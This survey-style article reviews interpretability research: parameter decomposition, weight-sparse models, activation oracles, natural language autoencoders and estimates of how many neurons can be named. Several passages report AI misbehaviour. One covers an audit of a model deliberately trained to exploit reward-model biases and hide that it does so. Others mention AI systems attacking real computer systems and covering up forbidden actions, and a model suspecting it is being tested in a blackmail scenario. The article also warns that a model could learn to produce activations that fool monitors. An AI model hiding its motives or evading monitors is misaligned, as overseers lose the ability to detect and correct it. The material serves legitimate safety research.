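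An automatic procedure labelled the pieces, and the researchers read examples for those they studied closely. Many were easy to name, such as one in the attention weights that responds to the word "it" and another that responds to "and", "or" and "but". Others were harder to name. The label for one piece missed that it responds to tokens right at the start of a text, and the researchers couldn't work out what another was predicting. On a test of whether a piece's examples have something in common, VPD did about as well as standard transcoders once the researchers left out examples where the piece's importance was below 0.1.

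A piece can also need two descriptions. For example, one piece in the attention weights reads strongly from nearly all linking verbs, such as "is" and "seems", but is usually important only when the verb follows a word like "it" or "there". A label based on its activation would mention linking verbs in general, while a label based on its importance would mention phrases like "there is".

VPD also leaves something unexplained. With every piece at full strength, the model's loss was 2.72, almost the same as the original 2.71. With only the pieces marked as important on each token, the loss was 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. A longer search for damaging combinations also ruined the predictions, although Bushnaq and colleagues argue that no decomposition should be expected to survive every such attack.

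A small, readable circuit can be misleading, as the researchers show with the sentence "The princess lost her crown". The model gives "her" a probability of 59%. Six pieces alone raised this to 90%. They form two paths, one carrying the femaleness of "princess" and the other responding to the verb "lost". But when the remaining pieces were set to the worst strengths found, the probability fell below 0.05%. A circuit that held up much better, at 44%, needed 150 pieces, and the researchers did not try to explain all of them. The six pieces can produce the answer, but they leave out most of what the model does to rule out other answers.

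Some of the names given to parts are accurate enough to act on. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* describes a part of a model that recognises the eyes of emoticons such as ":(". The researchers rewrote this part to promote the letter "o", and the edited model then gave every emoticon a shocked face. The side effects were similar to those of ordinary fine-tuning, though somewhat larger.

Pieces that are always active remain difficult. The researchers found that two of them, important on 97% and nearly 100% of tokens, together make attention heads attend to recent words. But in the online discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one participant expected the method to have trouble separating several circuits in the same layer if all were active on every token.

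### Training models to be easier to take apart

Researchers can also train a model to have less tangled parts, instead of taking apart a finished one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) forced most of a transformer's weights to be exactly zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. On a set of simple tasks, the resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with a similar loss. Ablating a circuit's few components severely damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

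*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the individual nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers have a describable role, far more than in ordinary models.

At a given size, a model with fewer nonzero weights predicts text less well, and Gao and colleagues found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. Comparing models with a similar loss doesn't show this drawback, because the sparse model needs more resources to reach that loss. The method also produces a new model and doesn't explain the ones people already use. To connect the two, Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside existing ordinary ones, with linear maps called bridges that translate between their activations at each layer.

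### DeepMind's change of direction

During 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team dropped the goal of fully reverse-engineering models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains the change and proposes working directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI safe, and checking progress on measurable tasks with today's models. It recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing, steering and reading the model's written reasoning, and developing new ones only when those fail.

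The team's leader, Neel Nanda, had come to doubt that the original goal was achievable. He told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead, because he saw no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. Simple methods had also worked well in practice. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model could tell it was being tested, in which simple steering was more effective than complex methods.

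One critic replied in a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that nobody can predict how the most important discoveries will be useful, and that Newton and Darwin could not have justified their work by predicting its uses. VPD appeared about five months later and is some evidence that complete decomposition was worth pursuing. But so far it has worked on a model with 67 million parameters, while Nanda's doubts concern models thousands of times larger.

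## Translating activations directly into sentences

Researchers can also train a language model to describe a whole activation in ordinary sentences, without first searching for individual parts. An activation here is the full residual stream vector at one token position, usually in a middle or late layer. Thousands of neurons and attention heads add to this vector, so the description covers their combined output.

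### Answering questions about an activation

In *LatentQA*, Pan and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. The training needed examples with known answers, which are hard to get because nobody knows everything an activation contains. So they gave the target model an instruction, such as to talk about quantum mechanics, recorded its activations, and paired these with questions whose answers followed from the instruction. The trained model beat competing probes at tasks such as working out a hidden system prompt (the instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation starts).

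Karvonen and colleagues call such models activation oracles. They found that oracles answer better after training on a simpler task that needs no hand-made labels, such as reproducing the words just before the activation.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* and were cautious about the results. Rewording a question could raise or lower the scores by 10%. One oracle, asked about a model's answer to a query on bypassing electronic locks, confidently made up a reason involving memorable brand names. They used a basic training recipe with a single narrow dataset, so better oracles are surely possible. But the question itself always gives the oracle some information. If a researcher asks whether the model thought the user was a Russian speaker, the oracle can guess "yes"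 without using the activation.

### Training on a round trip

Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced at Anthropic in May 2026, need neither questions nor known answers. They consist of two networks, both built from copies of the target model. A verbalizer turns an activation into text, and a reconstructor tries to recover the activation from that text alone. A training step goes like this:

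1. The target model, whose weights stay fixed, processes some text. The researchers record an activation h and scale it to length 1.
2. The verbalizer receives a standard prompt in which h takes the place of one token's vector, and writes a text of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The reconstructor, which has only the target's layers up to the one that h came from, reads the text and outputs its estimate ĥ.
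4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the squared distance between h and ĥ. It adjusts the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, which makes texts that led to smaller errors more likely.

The measure of success is

variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. If guessing h̄ every time gives an average error of 0.8, and reconstructing from the text gives 0.2, the text explains 75% of the variance.

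An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never been given a late-layer activation in place of a word's vector. For a warm start, the researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what came next. They then trained both networks on these lists paired with the matching activations, which brought the variance explained to between 0.3 and 0.4. The round-trip training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

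This objective does not reward a text for being true or readable. In early runs without the warm start, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text while reconstruction kept improving. The final method penalizes a verbalizer for straying far from its warm-started version. Dubach (2026), in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, objects that the texts therefore inherit their voice from Opus 4.5, which was instructed to imagine what a model was "thinking about". So a text that reads like a train of thought is not evidence that the target model has one.

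The networks could also have developed a private code, in which particular wordings carry information that a human reader would miss. To check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the texts, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French before reconstruction. Each change reduced the variance explained only slightly, and the reduction didn't grow with training. Most of the information must therefore be in the meaning of the texts.

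### Replies in Russian

Early training versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language for no apparent reason. In one conversation, a user wrote a distressed message in English that mentioned vodka, and the model replied in Russian. The mention of vodka does not seem to explain the switch, because the verbalizer's texts referred to Russian at tokens before that word, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

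Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then counted the languages named in the texts for five such conversations, which had ended in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. The texts mentioned the language of the eventual reply long before the model started using it, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. The model seemed fixated, on very little evidence, on the idea that the user's first language was not English. This suggested that the training data contained faulty examples, in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not. They later found such examples in the data.

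Retraining without those examples would have tested the cause more directly. Still, the case shows the advantage of not having to ask a question, since probably no one would have thought to ask an oracle about the user's native language.

In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose correct answer was 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The verbalizer's texts suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and an attribution graph supported this.

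### Changing "rabbit" to "mouse"

A description can fit the context but be unrelated to what the model does next, so the researchers also tested some descriptions by intervening. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it completes with a line ending in "rabbit". The verbalizer's text mentioned a rabbit at the line break, before the model wrote the second line.

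They edited this text, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor converted both the original and the edited text into activations. With Δ for the difference between these two, they steered the model at the line break:

new activation = h + α × ‖h‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖

In this formula, h has its original length and α sets the strength of the steering. At an α of 0.5 or more, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the one reconstructed from the edited text had no effect in Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently in the older Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

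Since the edited text contains "mouse", the steering may just have promoted that word. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt included a line of code that rewarded even numbers, and the model nearly always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbalizer's text for the end of that line and steered with the difference. This produced odd answers more often than steering with a random vector did, although the edit didn't introduce the word "odd". The setup is fragile, and the model's behaviour on this prompt did not replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

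These experiments are better evidence for the reconstructor than for the verbalizer. They show that the reconstructor can turn a change of wording into a direction that the model responds to. It might produce a similar direction even if the edited text's other claims were wrong.

### Made-up details

Many of the claims are wrong. The text for the couplet also quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt.

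Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a language model to extract claims about the input from the verbalizer's texts and check them. False claims were common, and their rate stayed roughly flat throughout training. Claims about themes were more reliable than claims about details. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer might get the subject right but name a chronicle that isn't in the passage. Claims that recurred at several of the last ten tokens were more likely to be true than claims that appeared once. Deleting a true claim harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but only on average, so the effect on reconstruction doesn't reliably show whether a single claim is true.

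Anyone can check the claims discussed so far by reading the input, but claims about the model's reasoning can't be checked this way. A verbalizer that wrongly mentions a white jacket may also wrongly attribute a motive to the model. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recommends reading the texts for their themes and confirming anything important with another method.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, independently evaluated the autoencoders that Anthropic released for four open models. They measured how many claims in the descriptions the preceding text did not support. They also asked a separate language model to read only the description and pick the true continuation of the passage from ten candidates.

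| Target model | True continuation picked | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.0% | 76.4% |

The descriptions carry a lot of information, but the source text doesn't support most of their claims. The right-hand column probably overstates the share of false claims, because Lek and colleagues check claims only against that text. An accurate claim that the model plans to write "rabbit" could count as unsupported if the word hasn't appeared yet.

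They also trained new autoencoders on three open models and got a more worrying result than Anthropic's. As reconstruction improved, unsupported claims and writing faults both increased. An index combining the two correlated with the variance explained at between 0.78 and 0.96. Differences in the target models or in how the groups judged claims could explain the disagreement. Neither group found that more training makes the descriptions more truthful.

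### Identifying an activation without describing it

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that this is to be expected, because successful reconstruction shows only that a text contains enough information to identify the activation, not that it describes the activation correctly.

One of Lek and colleagues' examples fits this argument well. The source text gives a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the verbalizer produced "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". All three are wrong, but "Ellzell" has the same ending as "Grizzell", and the passage is about somebody's real name. Such errors could still allow a reconstructor to get quite close to the right activation.

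The paraphrasing test can't detect false statements that still help the reconstructor. Suppose a verbalizer always mentioned Tuesday when the activation came from a passage about chess, and the reconstructor had learned to associate Tuesday with chess. Translating "Tuesday" into French would preserve that signal, even though the passage had nothing to do with Tuesday.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) addresses the part of the problem caused by training the two networks together. It compares the usual reconstruction score with the score from an independent reconstructor, which could not adapt to the verbalizer during training. Lek and colleagues cite a study by Zhang and Turner in which autoencoders with different warm starts produced descriptions that differed in plausibility but reconstructed activations about equally accurately.

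Lek and colleagues point out that accurate information can also fail to increase the reward. Suppose an activation of length 1 is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. If it points right or left, the description "horizontal" is true and rules out the other two directions. But the reconstructor has to output a single vector, also of length 1. If it outputs "right", the squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, averaging 2. The average error is also 2 with no description, so "horizontal" doesn't increase the reward.

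Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between "right" and "up", the description "horizontal" now helps the reconstructor identify the original as "right". On three models, Flow-NLA kept most of the gain in useful information, with smaller increases in unsupported claims and writing faults. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that it still rewards a description for predicting the activation, not for being true.

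### An audit with a known answer

A flawed description can still be a useful lead. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had deliberately given a hidden motive. Its training data described a made-up academic paper listing supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's replies during training. The model then learned to exploit those biases and hide that it was doing so. As a result, it had odd habits such as adding chocolate to recipes, and an AI agent had to discover the motive behind them.

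According to Anthropic, agents that saw no training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. Dubach notes that this comparison favors the method. When agents could search the pretraining data, they found the planted documents almost at once, and the autoencoder gave no benefit. He adds that people auditing a real model usually can't search its data this way, so the harder test, without data access, is also more realistic.

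The choice of layer made success a little easier than it would be in practice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the autoencoder on a layer near the middle of the model, where earlier work had already found a feature for reward-model bias. Descriptions from autoencoders trained on a later layer included individual biases but not the idea that connects them. An auditor facing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

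The verbalizer also started as a copy of the altered model, so its own weights contained knowledge of the made-up paper. It may have named the paper partly from that knowledge rather than from the activation. This hardly matters to an auditor, who learns the motive either way, but it makes the output weaker evidence of what the activation contained.

The verbalizer can also miss things. In a simulated blackmail scenario, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected a test. The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned this suspicion less often than the model's own writing did, partly because the researchers sampled only fifty tokens from each long response. But even at tokens right next to a written statement of suspicion, the descriptions did not mention it. So when a description leaves out a topic, that is weak evidence that the model isn't representing it.

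### What the descriptions leave out

The main difficulty in using these texts to name components is that each one describes a single activation, at one layer and one position. The next token gets a new text, whereas a good name for a neuron can be reused because the neuron's output vector is the same everywhere. The verbalizer also doesn't show which part of the activation led to a particular phrase. If a text mentions Russian, finding a Russian neuron would still take interventions or attribution scores.

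A variance explained of 0.6 to 0.8 also means that the text leaves 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained. This remainder resembles the reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder, which can affect the model's answer even though nobody can describe it. Scaling every activation to length 1 also discards its size. And because the reconstructor can learn the average activation, a description never needs to include what is constant across texts, so components that are always active could easily go unmentioned.

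The model may be unable to put some information into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a backdoor, which might be unable to state its trigger even when other methods can detect it.

### How much a model can report

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers estimated how much of a model's activity is available for verbal report. They used the Jacobian lens, which gives each token a direction that makes the model more likely to say it, and defined the J-space as the set of vectors formed by adding a small number of these directions. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Claude's J-space contains a few dozen concepts at any moment and makes up under 10% of the model's internal activity.

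The researchers removed the most active J-space contents at every position to see what the rest does. Claude still wrote fluently and was about as good as before at answering multiple-choice questions and finding facts in passages. Its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero, and it became worse at summaries and rhyming poems than a much smaller intact model.

In a more precise experiment, the researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped the J-space direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude answered "French" when asked to name the language, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model must therefore have at least one other representation of the language, which it uses for writing and which the swap did not change.

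People may still be able to describe the nine tenths of a model outside the J-space, because the J-space contains what the model is disposed to say, and people can describe things it never mentions. For instance, a researcher can name a neuron that tracks singular subjects even if the model's grammar works without the J-space. Natural language autoencoders also recover well over half of the variance from text, which suggests that words can convey much of what lies outside the J-space, though the two figures measure different things and are hard to compare. The J-space's small share is still a reason not to rely on a model's own account of itself when naming its parts.

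### Why Anthropic now favours these tools

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) announced that Anthropic's team had shifted its focus away from fully explaining how models work. A complete account had proved difficult, while translating activations into text was proving practical. The team now prioritizes research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

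One reason to translate activations into sentences is that developers have mostly monitored models by reading their outputs and written reasoning, and this is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators then want to know what the model was representing when it acted, and they have to explain the answer to the public, which is easier with a paragraph of English than with a graph of hundreds of nodes.

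In May, the verbalizer required a lot of computation because it writes hundreds of tokens for every activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues considered it impractical to read every position in a transcript of more than about ten thousand tokens. By December, Anthropic was running production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, although Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

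The target model stays fixed while an autoencoder trains, so it isn't trained to make its activations look harmless. But Dubach warns that if a developer rewarded a model for activations that translate into reassuring text, the model could learn to produce them without changing its behavior. Regular monitoring makes this warning more pressing.

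## Surveys of whole models: what share of neurons can be named

Researchers' estimates of the share of a language model's neurons that can be named individually range from under 2% to over 90%. Newer models and better tools explain some of the gap, but the researchers also counted different things.

| Survey | Model | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | a small one-layer model | a human rating of each neuron, from 0 to 14 | the median neuron scored 0 |
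| OpenAI, 2023 | GPT-2 XL | neurons that passed the project's most generous test | about 1.7% |
| Cammarata, October 2026 | Qwen3-32B | neuron poles with one main job | roughly 90% |
| Tigges and colleagues, November 2026 | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | neurons with one role, or one that far outweighs the rest | a majority |
| inneratom-ai, November 2026 | 23 open models | share of neurons a model needs on each token | 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3, falling with size |

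### The low counts of 2023

A median of 0 means the rater could form no hypothesis for at least half of the neurons. The model may not have been representative of larger ones, though, because its single layer meant no neuron could use the output of an earlier neuron.

In OpenAI's project, only about 0.3% of GPT-2 XL's neurons had a description scoring at least 0.8. Cammarata, who started the project, gives 1.7%, or about 5,200 neurons, for its most generous measure. The choice of measure alone therefore changed the count by a factor of about five. Both figures also depend on how well GPT-4 wrote descriptions, so they are closer to a lower limit than to an estimate of how many neurons can be named.

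### Neurons that grow offshoots

Cammarata's 90% comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. About another 7% of the neuron poles had two related jobs, and he did not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. Even in the smaller Qwen3-8B, which has 884,736 poles, 2% to 4% would be about 18,000 to 35,000 poles. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters, but he treats the 90% figure as a rough indication and kept it partly because early readers of the essay felt lost without a number.

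Cammarata thinks that neurons that seem to have several jobs acquired them by spreading into neighbouring patterns during training, as the "iy" neuron spread to "diy" and "do it yourself". He calls this recursive generalization. If he is right, a neuron's jobs should form a chain, with each job related to the one before it. Under superposition, the jobs would be unrelated, so knowing one would tell you almost nothing about the others.

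Most of his evidence comes from the image model InceptionV1. He trained improved versions of it across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car where a larger network had several, but these neurons did not mix unrelated things. He also retrained the original, messier design and tracked the neurons he found hardest to interpret. They too came to respond to things close to what they already detected. He then went back to a circuit that he and Chris Olah had found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. At the time, they thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. He now reports that no later neuron uses that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit of the same kind.

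According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the famous neuron for cat faces and car fronts responds to a V shape that both have in common. This description is better than "cat faces and car fronts" because it can be tested. If it is right, the neuron should respond to other V shapes but not to a cat seen from the side.

Someone who expects two jobs to be related can usually find a connection, especially if it can run through several steps. To test for this, researchers could mix the real pairs with random pairs of jobs from different neurons, then ask raters who don't know which are which whether the two jobs in each pair are related. If raters said yes to half of the random pairs, the 7% of poles with "two related jobs" would be weak evidence against arbitrary mixing.

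Chris Potts of Stanford University told MIT Technology Review that the essay was little more than a hunch. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the answer. The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* that Goodfire discussed an acquisition or partnership with OpenAI, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during the talks.

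### Removing the weakest activations

Tigges and colleagues (including Cammarata), also at Goodfire, published the essay's technical companion. They describe three ways neurons could have been hopeless to study. Single neurons might rarely have an identifiable role. A neuron's extreme activations might come from inputs too varied for any short description. Or the descriptions might be too vague to predict when it activates.

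Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Another expert, the shared expert, runs on every token. In each layer, the chosen experts have 4,096 neurons in total. They kept the 320 most strongly activated on each token and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

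If the loss rose from 2 to 2.058, for example, the probability of the actual next token would typically fall by about 6%, such as from 50% to 47%. That is a small drop given how much was removed, and it fits the finding that most of a neuron's influence comes from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. A description that covers only the strong activations would therefore cover most of the neuron's effect on the output.

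Ranking by strength can still discard useful activations, such as the small positive ones that gated neurons produce when both readings are negative. Tigges and colleagues treat these double-negative activations separately to restore the model's reasoning after the cut.

The 92.2% also leaves out the shared expert, which the experiment left unchanged. inneratom-ai calculates that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons when the shared expert's neurons are included. The figures fit a shared expert with 512 neurons per layer, since (320 + 512) / (4,096 + 512) is 18%. If all the neurons are ranked together, the model needs 12% to stay within the same rise in loss.

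### Counting roles by tracing connections

To find out how many roles a neuron has, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drove its activation on each text and which later components used its output. They grouped the results into what they call modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered overwhelmingly more than the others. One neuron, for example, is mainly about Colorado and has a rare mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

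Modes are more useful than topics for understanding what a neuron does, but counting them still involves a choice. The "John" neuron in Llama has the same effect in the prompt about a password cracker and the one about a Gospel writer, but the earlier neurons that drive it presumably differ. Whether this counts as one mode or two depends on how much weight the grouping gives to the earlier neurons and how much to the effect.

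Having few modes would not show that neurons are special unless random directions had more. Tigges and colleagues include random directions in activation space as a baseline. A random direction belongs to no particular neuron and usually mixes the activity of many. If random directions also sorted neatly into one or two modes, the neatness would come from the grouping method or the texts, not from the neurons. This concern is plausible because sparse autoencoder features from untrained networks can have descriptions that score nearly as well as those from trained ones.

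### Predicting a neuron from its description

Research agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote descriptions, which Tigges and colleagues tested in several ways.

In the detection test, the judge model was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. That score is high, but random text makes the test fairly easy. If a neuron activates strongly in only 1% of passages, and the judge is right about 95% of passages of each kind, only 16% of the passages it picks will strongly activate the neuron. The judge would find it harder to rule out passages that nearly fit the description than random text.

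The simulation test is more demanding because it uses the model's own predictions. The activations that a simulator predicts from the description take the place of the real ones. One can write the score as

recovery = (loss with the neuron ablated − loss with simulated activations) / (loss with the neuron ablated − lowest loss that could be restored)

Tigges and colleagues report a recovery of 73% for the range where neurons are strongly active. This is a share of the improvement that the best possible replacement would achieve, and it would be lower as a share of all the damage from ablation. For example, if ablation raised the loss from 2.000 to 2.010 and the best possible replacement brought it back to 2.002, a recovery of 73% would mean a loss of about 2.004. An error in the description lowers the score only if it matters to the model, which makes the test more relevant than correlation,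 but the test provides little information about weak activations.

They also had a model use the descriptions to write new text, which activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This would be hard to do with a vague description, but a description that covers only one of a neuron's triggers could be enough.

The results of all these tests depend on the text used. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that interpretability is supposed to help with behaviour nobody has seen yet, so results on familiar text matter less than results on strange text. testingthewaters proposes tests on random strings of words, "glitch" tokens that make models misbehave, jailbreaks, system prompts, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, and suggests judging an explanation by whether it predicts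 the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does. This argument doesn't show that the descriptions fail on such text, but the apparent meaning of neurons has changed between datasets before, as in BERT, and an auditor looking for a backdoor cares most about unusual prompts.

### Larger models use more neurons per token

inneratom-ai asked whether the sparsity that Tigges and colleagues found in one model holds elsewhere. The study covered 17 dense models, which have no separate experts, and six mixture-of-experts models, with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. For each it fixed the allowed rise in loss at the same 2.9% and measured how many neurons the model had to keep on each token.

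In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share. In Gemma 3 it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed rose about 20-fold:

| Family | Parameters | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 100x | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5x |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 23x | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1x |
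| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 7x | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3x |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 4x | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4x |

The falling share suggests that individual neurons become more selective in larger models, which should make them easier to name. The number matters more for explaining a whole prediction, because 286,000 neurons is far more than anyone can examine. If 3% of them had no known function, about 8,600 neurons would be unexplained on every token.

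The number probably overstates how many neurons a token requires. The procedure ranks neurons by activation, but a neuron's effect also depends on the length of its output vector and on what later layers do with it. Ranking neurons by attribution scores might give a smaller number. The test also preserves nearly everything the model does on a token, whereas a narrow task requires far fewer neurons. In Llama, about 200 were enough to choose between "is" and "are".

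The study also found that neurons in mixture-of-experts models can look more selective than they are. A neuron looks selective if its strongest activations fall on only a few different tokens, but a neuron inside an expert only receives the tokens that the router sends there. If a neuron responds to every kind of number but its expert mostly receives years, it will look like a neuron for years. In two models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's grouping of tokens with one from k-means, a standard clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from grouping the tokens. This may not apply to the model that Goodfire tested, where routing depends much less on the token itself, and inneratom-ai has not yet run the check there.

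None of this tests whether neurons can be named. A model could need 286,000 neurons per token and each could still have a good description, so the study's title, *LLMs are not already clean*, is stronger than its evidence. A planned labelling study would test the 90% figure directly.

### The theoretical case against superposition in neurons

Linsefors expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons, and she argues mainly from theory. She limits the claim to well-trained networks that are close to full capacity, because a network with spare capacity does not need to compress anything.

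One of her reasons is noise. In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/64. If 100 other features are active at equal strength, their combined interference with the feature being read is about √100/64, or 0.16 of its strength. A neuron can filter this out by activating only above a threshold of, say, 0.5. But if the neurons themselves also held mixtures of features, a threshold on each neuron could not separate them, and the next layer would start from a noisier signal. Another of her reasons is that error correction to fix this would probably take more resources than it is worth.

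She also sees much less need for compression in the neurons than in the residual stream. Each layer has its own neurons, but they all write into the same residual stream, so the stream has to be crowded. Her last reason is that VPD, the method that splits a model's weights into simple pieces, found fewer live pieces in the MLP blocks than there were neurons.

*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* supports her on one point. It re-examined a toy network that seemed to compute 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons, and did better than a network that computed 50 of them and ignored the rest. The advantage came from a flaw in the set-up, in which a noisy residual stream mixed the inputs together in the target outputs. It grew with the amount of mixing and disappeared without it. The network is therefore probably not an example of neurons computing in superposition,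 though a toy network can't show that real networks never do it.

One objection is that models store far more facts than they have neurons. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how an MLP can do this. The paper gives a formula for building an MLP, without training, that stores F facts with a number of weights proportional to F log F, the best possible rate. Earlier experiments cited in the paper found that real language models come close to this rate. For example, an MLP with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 neurons has about 8 million weights. If the constant of proportionality were 1 and the logarithm base 2, it could store roughly 430,000 facts, or more than 100 per neuron.

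So neurons must share facts, but the sharing needn't be arbitrary. A "Texas" neuron can help with facts about Dallas, Houston and Austin and still have a single function. The construction by Garcia and colleagues shows what an MLP could do, but trained models may store their facts in a more orderly way. As some evidence of this, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons in Llama added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

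The VPD result is weaker support than it looks because it comes from one small model, and the pieces that VPD marked as important did not fully reproduce that model's predictions. The count may omit whatever those pieces lack.

Linsefors's claim also differs from Goodfire's. Linsefors could be right about superposition even if most neurons remained hard to name, because features that are merely rotated away from the neuron axes also make neurons look polysemantic.

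### How the cutoff changes the count

Cammarata acknowledges that his percentages depend on how weak an activation can be and still count. One neuron's strongest activations are about the Titanic, and its weaker ones include other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. With a low cutoff, the neuron covers a loosely connected set of topics rather than one ship, and a strict rater might say it has two or three functions. When he looked more closely at some sets of neurons and considered only strong activations, about 97% were free of arbitrary mixtures of topics, though these samples were small.

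Researchers also have to decide how to set the cutoff. A percentile takes the same share of tokens for every neuron, so the top 3% of a million tokens is always 30,000. If a neuron is strongly active on only 100 of those, it is weakly active or nearly inactive on the other 29,900, and its description will look poor. Taking everything above half of the neuron's maximum would avoid this, but a single extreme activation could then push the cutoff above most of its ordinary activations. Cammarata prefers to set the cutoff by each neuron's own range and is somewhat against standardizing. This is sensible for studying one neuron, but it makes a percentage for the whole model hard for others to reproduce.

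Whether a neuron has one job also depends on how closely the things it responds to must be related. "Iy" and "diy" are related by spelling, and "diy" and "do it yourself" by meaning, but "iy" and "do it yourself" have no direct connection. A neuron that responds to all three has one job if each item only has to be related to some other item, but at least two if every item has to be related to every other. A neuron that responds to the same idiom in two languages raises a similar choice. Cammarata thinks these decisions matter little and that the reason why things share a neuron matters more. But they matter a good deal to someone writing a description, because a chain of associations is harder to describe briefly than a single concept.

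The test can also be wrong in the other direction. One of Cammarata's tools indicated that the Titanic neuron had unrelated functions. On inspection, the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat", which the tool missed because it analyzed only the preceding text.

### Naming the neurons and understanding the model

According to *Media Monitor*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. His figure and the 90% refer to different things, because knowing that a neuron is about the Titanic doesn't explain how the model uses it together with hundreds of thousands of others. Cammarata himself says that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter, and that some people have taken his claims too far. Neel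 Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture much.

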